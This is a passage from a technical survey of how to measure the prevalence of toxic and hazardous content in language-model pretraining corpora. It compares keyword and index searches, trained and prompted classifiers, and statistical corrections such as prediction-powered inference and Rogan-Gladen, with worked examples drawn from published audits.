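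Other methods start from a random sample of the corpus itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses expert labels to measure how far the classifier's average is off, then subtracts that error from its average on the full corpus. Suppose the corpus has 1 million pages with a true prevalence of 2 percent, and the classifier has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate. Experts label a further 2,000 random pages and find 36 hazardous ones. The classifier flagged 29 of these and missed 7, and it also flagged 100 harmless pages.

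1. The flagged share of the corpus is 6.5 percent.
2. In the labeled sample, the classifier flagged 129 pages when only 36 were hazardous. It overcounted by 93 pages in 2,000, or 4.65 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier.
3. The estimated prevalence is 6.5 − 4.65, or 1.85 percent.
4. The 95 percent margin depends mostly on how much the classifier's error varies from page to page. The variance of that error is about 0.051, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.051 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.99 percentage points.

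The prediction-powered estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is, as long as nobody trained the classifier on the labeled pages. The expert labels alone give 1.8 percent, plus or minus 0.58 percentage points. Adding the classifier widens that margin because it makes so many false alarms. If its false-positive rate were 0.2 percent, the prediction-powered margin would be about 0.33 points.

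*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents a version of the calculation above that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 leaves the calculation unchanged, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert labels. With a suitable weight, the variance is no larger than with expert labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.22, which reduces the margin to 0.53 points.

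Choosing more carefully which pages the experts read helps more. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. The researcher decides how likely each document is to go to an expert, and this probability may depend on the classifier's output as long as it is known and above zero. A model then predicts the label of every document. For a document that an expert has read, the method adds a correction:

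corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

Suppose experts read 1,000 of the 65,000 flagged pages and 1,000 of the 935,000 unflagged ones, so the selection probabilities are 1 in 65 and 1 in 935. If the model's prediction for a flagged page is 0.25, the page gets the value 0.25 + 65 × 0.75, or 49, when an expert confirms it as hazardous, and 0.25 − 65 × 0.25, or −16, when an expert clears it. These values make no sense as labels for single pages, but their average over the corpus is an unbiased estimate of prevalence. If the experts find 246 hazardous pages among the flagged ones and 4 among the unflagged, the estimate is (246 × 65 + 4 × 935) ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.97 percent, with a margin of about 0.40 points.

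| Method (true prevalence 2%) | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 6.50% | ±0.05 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.87% | ±1.31 |
| Expert labels alone | 1.80% | ±0.58 |
| Prediction-powered | 1.85% | ±0.99 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 1.81% | ±0.53 |
| Design-based, half the labels on flagged pages | 1.97% | ±0.40 |

The flagged share has by far the smallest margin of error and is the only estimate that is badly wrong. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has the largest margin because it uses the labels only to estimate error rates and does not use the finding that 36 of 2,000 random pages were hazardous. It is most useful when an auditor has error rates from elsewhere and no random sample from the corpus.

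Egami and colleagues tested their approach on real labeling tasks. On a misinformation task, a language model's labels were 77.6 percent accurate. The share of misinformation estimated from the model's labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true share less than 1 percent of the time. When 100 expert labels were added, the design-based intervals contained the true share 96 percent of the time. The combined estimate was only slightly more precise than one from the expert labels alone, with a typical error of 4.3 points instead of 5.0.

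These methods are also less reliable when hazardous content is rare. In the worked example, 4 hazardous pages that the classifier had not flagged account for almost a fifth of the estimate, and each one adds 935 pages to the total. If the experts had found none, the usual formula would have given that part of the estimate a margin of error of zero, even though the classifier had missed about 4,000 hazardous pages. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines predictions with adaptively selected labels, reports that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events. An auditor who finds few or no hazardous pages in a sample should use exact bounds like the one for 3,000 clean pages. All of these methods also assume that the expert labels are correct, which is hard to believe given the low agreement between coders on many tasks.

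### When measured prevalence is used to predict behavior

To test whether corpus content predicts behavior, a researcher might regress a measure of model behavior on the flagged share of each model's corpus. Misclassification can strengthen the estimated relationship as well as weaken it, so a detected effect may not be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that misclassification can only weaken the relationship. That assumption holds for ordinary least-squares regression with a single predictor when the errors are unrelated to anything else in the analysis.

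If the classifier has the same error rates in every corpus, its errors don't change the correlation between hazardous content and behavior across corpora, but they make the slope too steep. The classifier from the worked example shrinks the gaps between corpora to three quarters of their true size, so a difference of one percentage point in flagged content appears to have an effect a third larger than a difference of one percentage point in actual prevalence.

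If the false-positive rate instead varies at random from corpus to corpus, it adds noise and pushes the estimated effect towards zero. For rare content, it can reduce the estimate to almost nothing. Suppose prevalence averages 0.001 percent with a standard deviation of 0.0005 percent, while the false-positive rate averages 0.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.01 percent. A true correlation of 0.8 between prevalence and behavior would then show up as about 0.04, and a researcher could easily conclude that the corpus doesn't matter.

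The bias can go in either direction when the errors are related to the outcome or to another predictor. TeBlunthuis and colleagues illustrate this by comparing human toxicity labels for 448,000 news site comments with the output of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Perspective was 92 percent accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but there was no detectable relationship when the human labels were used. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74 percent accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

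Something similar could happen with corpora. Suppose the medical and news text that raises a corpus's false-positive rate also makes models more polite. Corpora with a lot of this text would have high flagged shares and produce better-behaved models, so hazardous text could appear to improve behavior even if it made behavior worse.

Random errors in one predictor can also bias the estimated effects of others in the same regression. If the flagged share is a noisy measure of abuse, and abuse is more common in corpora with many forum posts, the estimated effect of the share of forum posts may include part of the effect of abuse.

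TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction that models the classifier's errors together with the relationship of interest. Of the four corrections they tested, only this one worked in all their main simulations, though it requires a correct description of how the errors arise. Egami and colleagues designed their method for text as the outcome, so it doesn't directly cover a regression in which corpus content is the predictor. When comparing corpora, the simplest remedy is to label a random sample from each and estimate each corpus's prevalence separately.

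### Do corpus audits make these corrections?

No audit of a pretraining corpus from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of them. Mendu and colleagues report the share of content their prompted classifier flagged as the proportion that is toxic, such as 4.1 percent of pages from Common Crawl. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard safety report for new datasets that includes the distribution of classifier scores and the frequency of harmful phrases, but no adjustment for error.

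Some researchers in neighboring fields make this adjustment. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies Forman's adjusted count to the verdicts of an AI judge. It also resamples the human-labeled data so that its final intervals reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Of 48 social science studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85 percent reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one used them to correct its results.

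The omission could matter a great deal for corpora. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) scored about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treated the 4.7 percent that scored 3 or more as harmful. On re-annotation, 85 percent of the documents with a score of 3 received a lower one, which would put them below the cutoff. The scores were meant for selecting training documents, not estimating prevalence, so false alarms mattered relatively little. As an estimate of the harmful share of the corpus, 4.7 percent is probably far too high.

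## Audits by keyword list and full-text search

The simplest way to audit a corpus is with a list of words. An auditor counts the documents that contain at least one of them and reports either the count or the share of the corpus. Software can now do this very accurately for trillions of tokens, but it is much less clear what the counts measure.

### How a list becomes a count

A program can scan a corpus and check every word against a keyword list, but each new list requires another scan. Auditors who plan many searches build an index first.

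An inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it and its positions in them, much like the index at the back of a book. For example, a corpus might contain three documents: "killing time at work", "police report a killing" and "time to report". The entry for "killing" lists document 1, position 1, and document 2, position 4, so a search for it returns two documents. A search for the phrase "killing time" keeps only documents where "time" comes directly after "killing", which leaves document 1.

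Before indexing, the software usually converts text to lower case and strips accents. It may also reduce words to their stems, so that "killing" and "kills" share an entry. These steps help a search find variants of a word but can also merge unrelated words.

A suffix array is an index that can be used to find and count exact strings of any length. To build one for the text "killing time at work, time at home", the software notes every point where a word begins and sorts these points alphabetically by the text that follows. The two places where "time at" begins end up next to each other, as do all occurrences of any other phrase. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last matching entries, which takes about 40 steps each in a corpus of a trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one such index is six times the size of the text, and describes a related compressed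 index, the FM-index, that is only 0.44 times the size of the text. The paper applies the FM-index to DCLM and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

An inverted index usually counts documents, while a suffix array counts occurrences. A page that repeats a slur 50 times adds 1 to the first count and 50 to the second.

Counts from a full-text index are reliable. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared an inverted index's counts of how often two terms appear together with counts from the batches of text that a model actually trained on. The correlation was 0.99. The index slightly overcounted pairs because many documents are longer than a training sequence, so two terms from the same document may never reach the model together.

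### Counting rules that change the answer

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) randomly sampled 1 percent of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020. They filtered the pages by language and searched the remaining 5,835,339 for terms from Hatebase, a collection of hate speech vocabulary. At least one term appeared on 17.78 percent of pages, three or more on 6.38 percent, and ten or more on 1.16 percent.

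Luccioni and Viviano required at least three matches on a page because single matches are so often false. The list then flagged a share of pages fairly close to those flagged by two hate speech classifiers, 4.02 and 5.24 percent, and Luccioni and Viviano concluded that all three methods suggested similar proportions. The agreement depends heavily on the threshold, since requiring one match would have flagged more than three times as many pages as either classifier, and requiring ten would have flagged less than a third as many. The methods also found different pages. The list picked up racial slurs, one classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages that the other flagged were pornography mentioning violence against ethnic groups.

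They also searched for sexual terms and found at least one on 2.36 percent of pages. They sorted the pages into thirds by a common quality score, which measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on text such as Wikipedia. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 3.11 percent of pages in the worst third and 0.42 percent in the best. For hate terms, the figures were 8.26 and 6.19 percent. Filtering by this score would therefore remove much of the pornography but leave most of the hate vocabulary.

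Document length matters as well. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for the same list of offensive terms. They also ran a classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. The results for C4, OSCAR (a web corpus) and peS2o (a collection of scientific papers) show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Corpus | Documents with a listed term | Documents flagged by classifier | Listed terms per million tokens | Median document length (tokens) |
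|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% | 1 | 227 |
| OSCAR | 8.97% | 9.58% | 514 | 423 |
| peS2o | 17.0% | 9.56% | 136 | 4,582 |

Elazar and colleagues were surprised to find that peS2o, the corpus of scientific papers, had the largest share of documents containing a listed toxic term among the ten corpora. But listed terms are only about a quarter as common per token in peS2o as in OSCAR. The papers probably rank higher by document because they are about 11 times as long as OSCAR's documents.

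Elazar and colleagues found only 47 uses of general offensive terms in C4, which its builders had filtered with a similar list. But the filter had missed 158,000 uses of possibly offensive terms for minorities, and the classifier still flagged more than 5% of documents.

### What the C4 list removed

The obscenity list used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the filter had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

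The list also removed some groups' writing far more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets and census data to estimate the dialect of each document. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The model may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets, but the gap is very large. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of removed documents, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

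Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with blocklists. Their findings imply that the list's false-positive rate depends on who wrote the text and what it is about, which also makes comparisons between corpora less reliable.

### The Apertus index

The largest published keyword audit covers the training data of Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built an inverted index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens. About 4.8 trillion came from English web pages selected for educational content and 3.6 trillion from pages in other languages. Most of the rest was computer code.

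They searched for three sets of terms. The first is Weaponized Words, a multilingual dictionary of slurs and other discriminatory language. The second is the obscenity list used for C4, which has versions in 28 languages. The third has 17 chemical terms they selected from a book on chemical weapons. The table gives their results in millions, with the number of terms on each list in parentheses.

| Language | Weaponized Words | Obscenity list | Chemical terms |
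|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,245.8 (592) | 661.6 (403) | 2.96 |
| French | 16.8 (44) | 202.5 (91) | 0.12 |
| German | 9.9 (31) | 14.9 (66) | 0.58 |
| Italian | 1.6 (21) | 18.5 (168) | 0.23 |
| Spanish | – | – | 0.22 |
| Portuguese | – | – | 0.22 |
| Dutch | – | – | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | – | – | 0.04 |
| Esperanto | – | 3.1 (37) | – |
| Arabic | – | 1.7 (38) | – |
| Filipino | – | 0.6 (14) | – |
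| Thai | – | 0.3 (31) | – |
| Kabyle | – | 0.0001 (22) | – |

It is unclear whether these numbers count documents or individual matches. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe them as documents that contain at least one term, but also as "millions of hits". A page containing "sex", "sexual" and "killing" is one document but could count as three hits if they added up the results for each term. Their indexing speed and running time imply about 5.3 billion English documents. If the figures count documents, about 23 percent of these contain a term from Weaponized Words and about 12 percent contain one from the obscenity list. The shares could be much lower if the figures count hits.

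Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report counts instead of shares because earlier research suggests that what a model learns and memorizes depends on how many times information occurs, not on its share of the corpus. This reason applies better to the chemical terms than to the slurs, which are more likely to affect a model's tone than its knowledge. The Apertus developers deliberately included up to eight copies of some good pages in other languages, and about 68 percent of the documents in the main European portion were duplicates. However, the index of that portion kept only one copy of each document, so its counts probably understate how often the model saw a term.

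General words account for much of the total. In English, "sex", "sexual" and "sexually" contributed 251.9 million to the obscenity list's figure. In other languages, words for "dying" and "killing" were among the most common matches from Weaponized Words. The most frequent chemical terms included glycerine, an ingredient of soap and cough syrup, and nitric acid, a raw material for fertilizer. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues acknowledge that most mentions of such chemicals have nothing to do with weapons, and that removing all the general terms would badly damage the model. They also found many non-English matches for rarer terms clearly connected to weapons, which they consider a reason to filter data in every language.

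They add that Apertus does well on toxicity tests even though its training data contains many listed words. This fits their view that many matches are harmless. But the developers had also filtered the data with toxicity classifiers in nine languages, and post-training may have improved the model's behavior too. One model is not enough to tell whether higher counts go with worse behavior.

### Words that match the wrong text

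Some of the Apertus figures seem to reflect names and ordinary words in other languages rather than obscenity. The French total for the obscenity list is about 14 times the German one, and three words that are vulgar in French, "con", "péter" and "bitte", make up 94 percent of it. The software ignores accents and capital letters, so "péter" also matches the name Peter. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed European languages other than English as a group. If they searched the whole group for the French terms, they would also have counted "con" where it means "with" in Italian and Spanish, and "bitte" where it means "please" in German.

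A similar mix-up would explain why Esperanto, a constructed language with little text on the web, has more matches than Arabic. Without its accent, one of Esperanto's three most common terms becomes "pico", which means "peak" in Spanish.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, give examples of individual false matches. In a related project, they indexed about 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, French and Swiss German text from FineWeb2, and searched some English data. One English search was for "transtrenders", a derogatory term for people accused of identifying as transgender because it is fashionable. The results included an investment firm called Transtrend, probably because the software reduces both words to the same stem. Most of the other top results discussed the term, and some condemned it.

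Longer phrases are more specific, but a match doesn't show whether the writer agrees with the phrase. A search for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism" returned news about court cases and a page where the phrase was part of a question answered "No". Only one of the five highest-ranked extracts plainly asserted the claim.

The type of search also affects the number of matches. In the small Swiss German index, 53 terms from Weaponized Words matched an average of 14.7 documents each when the search required the exact word. Allowing other forms of the word, and any one word of a phrase, raised the average to 210. Fuzzy search, which tolerates a misspelled letter or two, raised it to 520. An auditor who reports only the word list therefore omits a setting that can change the result 35-fold. The search software stops counting at 10,000 matches by default, so the averages for the three larger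 indexes, all below 10,000, are probably too low.

Lists of blocked websites have the same weakness. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that common blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocked sites partly by the share of their pages that contained forbidden expressions. It was designed to favor recall over precision, even though that meant blocking many harmless sites. This can be reasonable for a filter but not for an audit, which would count those harmless sites as hazardous.

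### Text that contains no listed word

A keyword list can miss hate expressed through innuendo. A list of substance names will also miss a technical document that describes a dangerous procedure but identifies its materials only by formulas, abbreviations or catalog numbers. The same list will match a newspaper article that names the substance in its headline.

Writers also change their vocabulary to avoid detection. After the Chinese government arrested the artist Ai Weiwei, many social media sites censored his name, and users began to write "AWW" or the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "Ai". Fuzzy search would not connect "love" with the artist. It also adds false matches in ordinary text, such as "climax" for "climate".

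*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) measured how much relevant text keyword searches miss, using 301 general search questions whose relevant documents were already labeled. A language model picked out the main terms of each question, and these matched an average of 69.6 percent of the relevant documents. Adding synonyms and associated terms suggested by the model raised the average to 85.0 percent, though it was only 45 percent for the hardest tenth of the questions.

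The longer lists also matched about 3.8 million documents per question, of which only about 190 were relevant, a precision of roughly 1 in 20,000. Ruckdeschel and colleagues therefore use keywords only as a first step, in combinations narrow enough to return a manageable number of documents, and then have other models rank the results. O'Brien and colleagues used their biology blocklist in much the same way. Recall could well be lower for hazardous text than for these questions, because its writers sometimes avoid the obvious words.

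Many languages also lack good lists. Weaponized Words has 592 terms in English but 21 in Italian, and the obscenity list has 14 in Filipino. In languages with little web text, counts would be low even if harmful content were just as common, because there is less text to search and there are fewer terms to search for. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues read these low counts as a sign that the languages contain less harmful content.

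### How well people choose keywords

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, give reasons to doubt that an auditor can solve some of these problems by thinking harder about the list. They asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a selective college, to list keywords for searching a collection of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The keywords had to pick out posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, and leave out the others. The participants could read a sample of the posts.

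The median participant listed eight words. Together, the participants listed 149 different words, and 66 percent of these were each listed by only one person. No two people produced the same list. In a second test, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, 59 percent of the words were each listed by only one person. Yet almost all the words were recognizably relevant, which suggests that people are bad at recalling keywords but good at recognizing them.

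A researcher could also have reached almost any conclusion by choosing a different list. King and colleagues used each participant's list to select posts about the bombing, then measured how positive or negative those posts were on average. Some lists picked out very negative posts, and others picked out fairly positive ones that expressed community spirit.

Lists that students write in one sitting are weak evidence about dictionaries that specialists maintain for years, but established lists also disagree. The German part of the Apertus data has about six times as many matches for Weaponized Words terms as the Italian part, but the Italian part has more matches for terms on the obscenity list.

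King and colleagues propose that computers suggest keywords and people choose among them. The user starts with some documents that are clearly about the subject. Classifiers look for similar documents in a larger collection, and the software ranks words by how well they distinguish these documents from the rest. The user picks the useful words and can repeat the process. In an audit of abusive text, this could reveal slang that nobody on the team knew, provided it appears in documents that resemble the starting set.

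### Where keyword search works well

Keyword search takes little computing power. Indexing and searching the Apertus data, including trial runs, took less than 0.1 percent of the computing power used to train the models. Once an index exists, most searches take seconds or less, so an auditor can try many keyword lists.

Keyword search is also transparent. King and colleagues point out that it may make more mistakes than a statistical classifier, but that users can easily see why each mistake happened and fix it by adding or removing a word. An auditor who notices that "péter" matches Peter can quickly correct the French count. Finding out why a neural network flagged a page is much harder.

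Other researchers can repeat a keyword count exactly, but only if they have the same list, search settings and index. Research teams have to request the Weaponized Words list, and its terms forbid publishing it. Ruckdeschel and colleagues know of only one public index of large corpora that is still available, infini-gram, which uses suffix arrays.

Full coverage matters most for rare material. If 1 page in 100,000 contains a technical term, a random sample of a million pages will include only about 10 such pages, while a search of the full index will find every page that uses the term in a searchable form. If the term has only one meaning, the result is close to a true occurrence count. Keyword search is most accurate for such terms and among the least accurate for words with several meanings, such as "sex" and "killing".

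For ambiguous terms, an auditor can estimate precision from a sample of the matches and correct the count, as Elazar and colleagues did for personal information. In The Stack, a corpus of computer code, their search pattern for phone numbers matched 505 million strings. Only 9 percent of the matches they checked were phone numbers, so they reduced the estimate to 45 million. The same pattern had a precision of 92 percent in C4, so applying one corpus's precision to the other would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

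## Estimates from trained and prompted classifiers

A classifier can use the text around a word, so in principle it can distinguish a page that uses a slur as an insult from a page that discusses slurs. Some auditors train a small model on thousands of labeled examples, while others prompt a large language model to label each page. Both kinds of classifier can recognize hazardous text that contains no words from a keyword list, but their mistakes are harder to explain than those of a keyword list.

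### From a score to a share

A trained toxicity classifier gives each text a number, usually between 0 and 1. Its developers have people label a large set of comments, then adjust the model until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The best-known example is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. An auditor picks a threshold, and the flagged share is the fraction of documents that score above it.

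The share of text a classifier flags depends heavily on the threshold. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to score about 100,000 sentences from the web. A threshold of 0.5 would flag 25 percent of them, and 0.75 would flag 5 percent. Researchers applying Perspective to web text have used thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that researchers often choose a threshold ad hoc and don't report it.

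An auditor who reads a score as the probability that a document is toxic can also overestimate that probability when toxic documents are rare. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalizes scores against a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities for that dataset, and 2 percent of the documents in the auditor's corpus are toxic. A text that scores 0.5 is equally typical of toxic and harmless comments, so its chance of being toxic stays at 2 percent. A text that scores 0.9 is nine times as typical of toxic comments as of harmless ones, which raises the odds from 2 to 98 to 18 to 98, a chance of about 16 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent only at a score of 0.98.

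In an early audit of this kind, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (*RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020) used Perspective to score the roughly 8 million documents on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, along with a public imitation of that corpus. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 4.3 percent of OpenAI's documents and 2.1 percent of the imitation's, even though OpenAI had excluded pages shared on certain offensive Reddit forums. Three of the researchers also judged 100 documents from the imitation and agreed with Perspective on 88 percent. A random sample of 100 would include only about two flagged documents, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of Perspective's precision or recall unless flagged documents were oversampled.

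### Toxic and topical pages in three corpora

Perspective works on short comments, while corpora consist of whole pages. Mendu and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o that labels a page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories. The table gives examples of the labels and shows how well the prompt identified toxic pages in a test.

| Category | Topical example | Toxic example | Precision | Recall |
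|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots | Promotion of racial hatred | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | A study of conspiracy theories | Health disinformation | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | Sexual health advice | Pornography | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | A lesson in ethical hacking | A guide to financial fraud | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | An addiction recovery program | A pro-anorexia forum | 0.59 | 0.83 |
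| Any category | | | 0.87 | 0.79 |

To build the test set, Mendu and colleagues took 1 million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o pick out any with even a remote connection to one of the harms, which left about 50,000. They chose pages from these to cover every topic and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two experts, each with more than five years of experience, labeled every page independently and reached an alpha of 0.77. They then discussed their disagreements. The final set includes 167 toxic and 211 topical labels.

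Precision is higher for toxic pages overall than for most individual categories, presumably because a page flagged in the wrong category can still be toxic. Many of the mistakes involve pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. The results may somewhat overstate the prompt's accuracy, because Mendu and colleagues describe revising it to improve its performance on this set of pages, although they also mention separate development data.

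They then ran the prompt on 1 million pages from each of three corpora. The table shows the percentage of pages it flagged.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
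| **Toxic: any category** | **4.1** | **2.1** | **3.9** |
| **Topical: any category** | **3.4** | **6.8** | **10.6** |

With a million pages per corpus, sampling error is negligible (about 0.04 percentage points for the toxic shares). Sexual content makes up about half of the toxic share in Common Crawl and much less in the other two corpora. The other four categories add up to 2.1 percent in Common Crawl, 1.9 percent in C4 and 3.4 percent in FineWeb, so by this measure FineWeb has more non-sexual toxic text than raw Common Crawl. But nearly half of that 3.4 percent is self-inflicted harm, the category with the lowest precision, for which the test set had only 12 toxic labels.

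The topical share is three times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues explain that quality filters remove many shopping pages, leaving a larger proportion of news, health and law.

### Correcting the percentages

These figures are flagged shares, which the Rogan-Gladen formula from the section on rare content should convert to prevalence. The formula requires a false-positive rate, which Mendu and colleagues don't report, but their other results imply one if each of the 167 toxic labels belongs to a different page.

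1. With a recall of 0.79, the prompt found about 132 of the 167 toxic pages.
2. With a precision of 0.87, it must have flagged about 152 pages, so about 20 were false positives.
3. The other 324 pages were not toxic, which makes the false-positive rate 20 ÷ 324, or about 6.1 percent.
4. The corrected prevalence for Common Crawl is (4.1 − 6.1) ÷ (79 − 6.1), or about −2.7 percent. For C4 it is −5.5 percent, and for FineWeb −3.0 percent.

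The false-positive rate would be lower if some pages had two toxic labels, but even with only 130 toxic pages it would be 4.3 percent, which is still above all three flagged shares.

Since prevalence can't be negative, the test set's error rates can't apply to the corpora. This is clearest for C4, where the prompt flagged 2.1 percent of pages. It therefore can't have wrongly flagged much more than 2.1 percent of the harmless pages, which is about a third of its false positive rate on the test set.

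This is because Mendu and colleagues deliberately filled the test set with hard cases. Most of its pages came from the 5 percent of the crawl that the first prompt had flagged as suspicious, and many are topical pages that share a subject with toxic ones. A random web page is more likely to be a shop or a hotel listing, which GPT-4o would rarely misclassify as hate speech.

Recall may not carry over either, because a toxic page that the first prompt missed had little chance of entering the test set. Mendu and colleagues checked that prompt on about 200 relevant pages found through search engines, and it caught all of them. But it kept only 5 percent of Common Crawl, while the final prompt labeled 4.1 percent toxic and 3.4 percent topical, which adds up to 7.5 percent. Unless many pages received both labels in different categories, either the first prompt missed many relevant pages or the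 final one labeled too many.

The figures are more plausible if we assume that all 20 false positives were topical pages. The prompt then wrongly flagged about 9.5 percent of the 211 topical pages and no safe ones. If it did the same in the corpora, and its recall was still 79 percent, prevalence would be about 4.8 percent in Common Crawl, 1.8 percent in C4 and 3.7 percent in FineWeb. With a recall of 50 percent, the figures would be 7.6, 2.9 and 5.8 percent. The corpora rank in the same order under both assumptions, but the prevalence estimates change.

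Auditors could get better estimates without another large scan. The prompt flagged about 41,000 of the million Common Crawl pages as toxic, and they could measure its precision on real corpus text by having experts label a random sample of a few hundred of these. Recall would take more work to measure, for the reasons given earlier.

### The same prompt on different models

Mendu and colleagues also tested their prompt on other language models and ran Perspective on the same 491 pages. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number that is low if either is low. The last column can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the 167 toxic labels.

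| Instrument | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pages flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 152 |
| Prompt on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 121 |
| Prompt on Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 54 |
| Prompt on a 32B version of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 106 |

With the same instructions and pages, the share of pages flagged ranges from 31 percent with GPT-4o to 2 percent with the version of R1 tested. Mendu and colleagues expected the other models to do worse because the prompt had been tuned on GPT-4o. More recent models would probably follow the instructions better, but an auditor who changes the model still needs to test the prompt again with the new one.

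A classifier's accuracy also depends on the type of text. Mendu and colleagues tried the GPT-4o version on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools, 522 of them toxic. Precision was 0.72 and recall 0.91, which implies a false-positive rate of about 16 percent. The prompt flagged about 26 percent more of these texts than were actually toxic, whereas on the web pages it had flagged about 9 percent fewer items than the experts had labeled toxic. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier that undercounts toxic items in one type of text will also undercount them in another.

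An auditor has to make many small choices in wording a prompt. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labelers of online comments, asks the model for a letter from A (very toxic) to D (not toxic), with definitions close to Jigsaw's. Some variants of the prompt also include the comment that the writer was answering. Others use a yes-or-no question or reverse the scale. All of these are reasonable ways to ask whether a comment is toxic.

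Large models are expensive to run on billions of pages, so developers often use them to train smaller ones. Mendu and colleagues used the prompted model's labels on about 250,000 pages to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. It has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, but these figures measure how well it reproduces the prompted model's labels, since no expert labeled its test pages. Most of its false positives were news-style reports of harmful events, which the prompted model also had trouble classifying. For hate and violence, HarmFormer found only 44 percent of the pages that the prompted model had labeled toxic.

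### Long pages

Most classifiers read a limited amount of text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each submitted text, a limit that its published documentation doesn't mention. If this limit already applied in 2020, and Gehman and colleagues submitted whole documents, their percentages describe only the first paragraph or so of each document. HarmFormer reads up to 1,024 tokens, enough for a typical C4 document but less than a quarter of a typical scientific paper.

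When they tested Perspective, Mendu and colleagues covered whole pages by splitting each one into chunks of 500 characters and taking the highest score. They flagged the page if that score exceeded 0.4, the threshold that had worked best on their development data. This method finds a short abusive passage anywhere on a page, but it also gives long pages more chances to produce a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless page of n chunks is

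1 − (1 − f)^n

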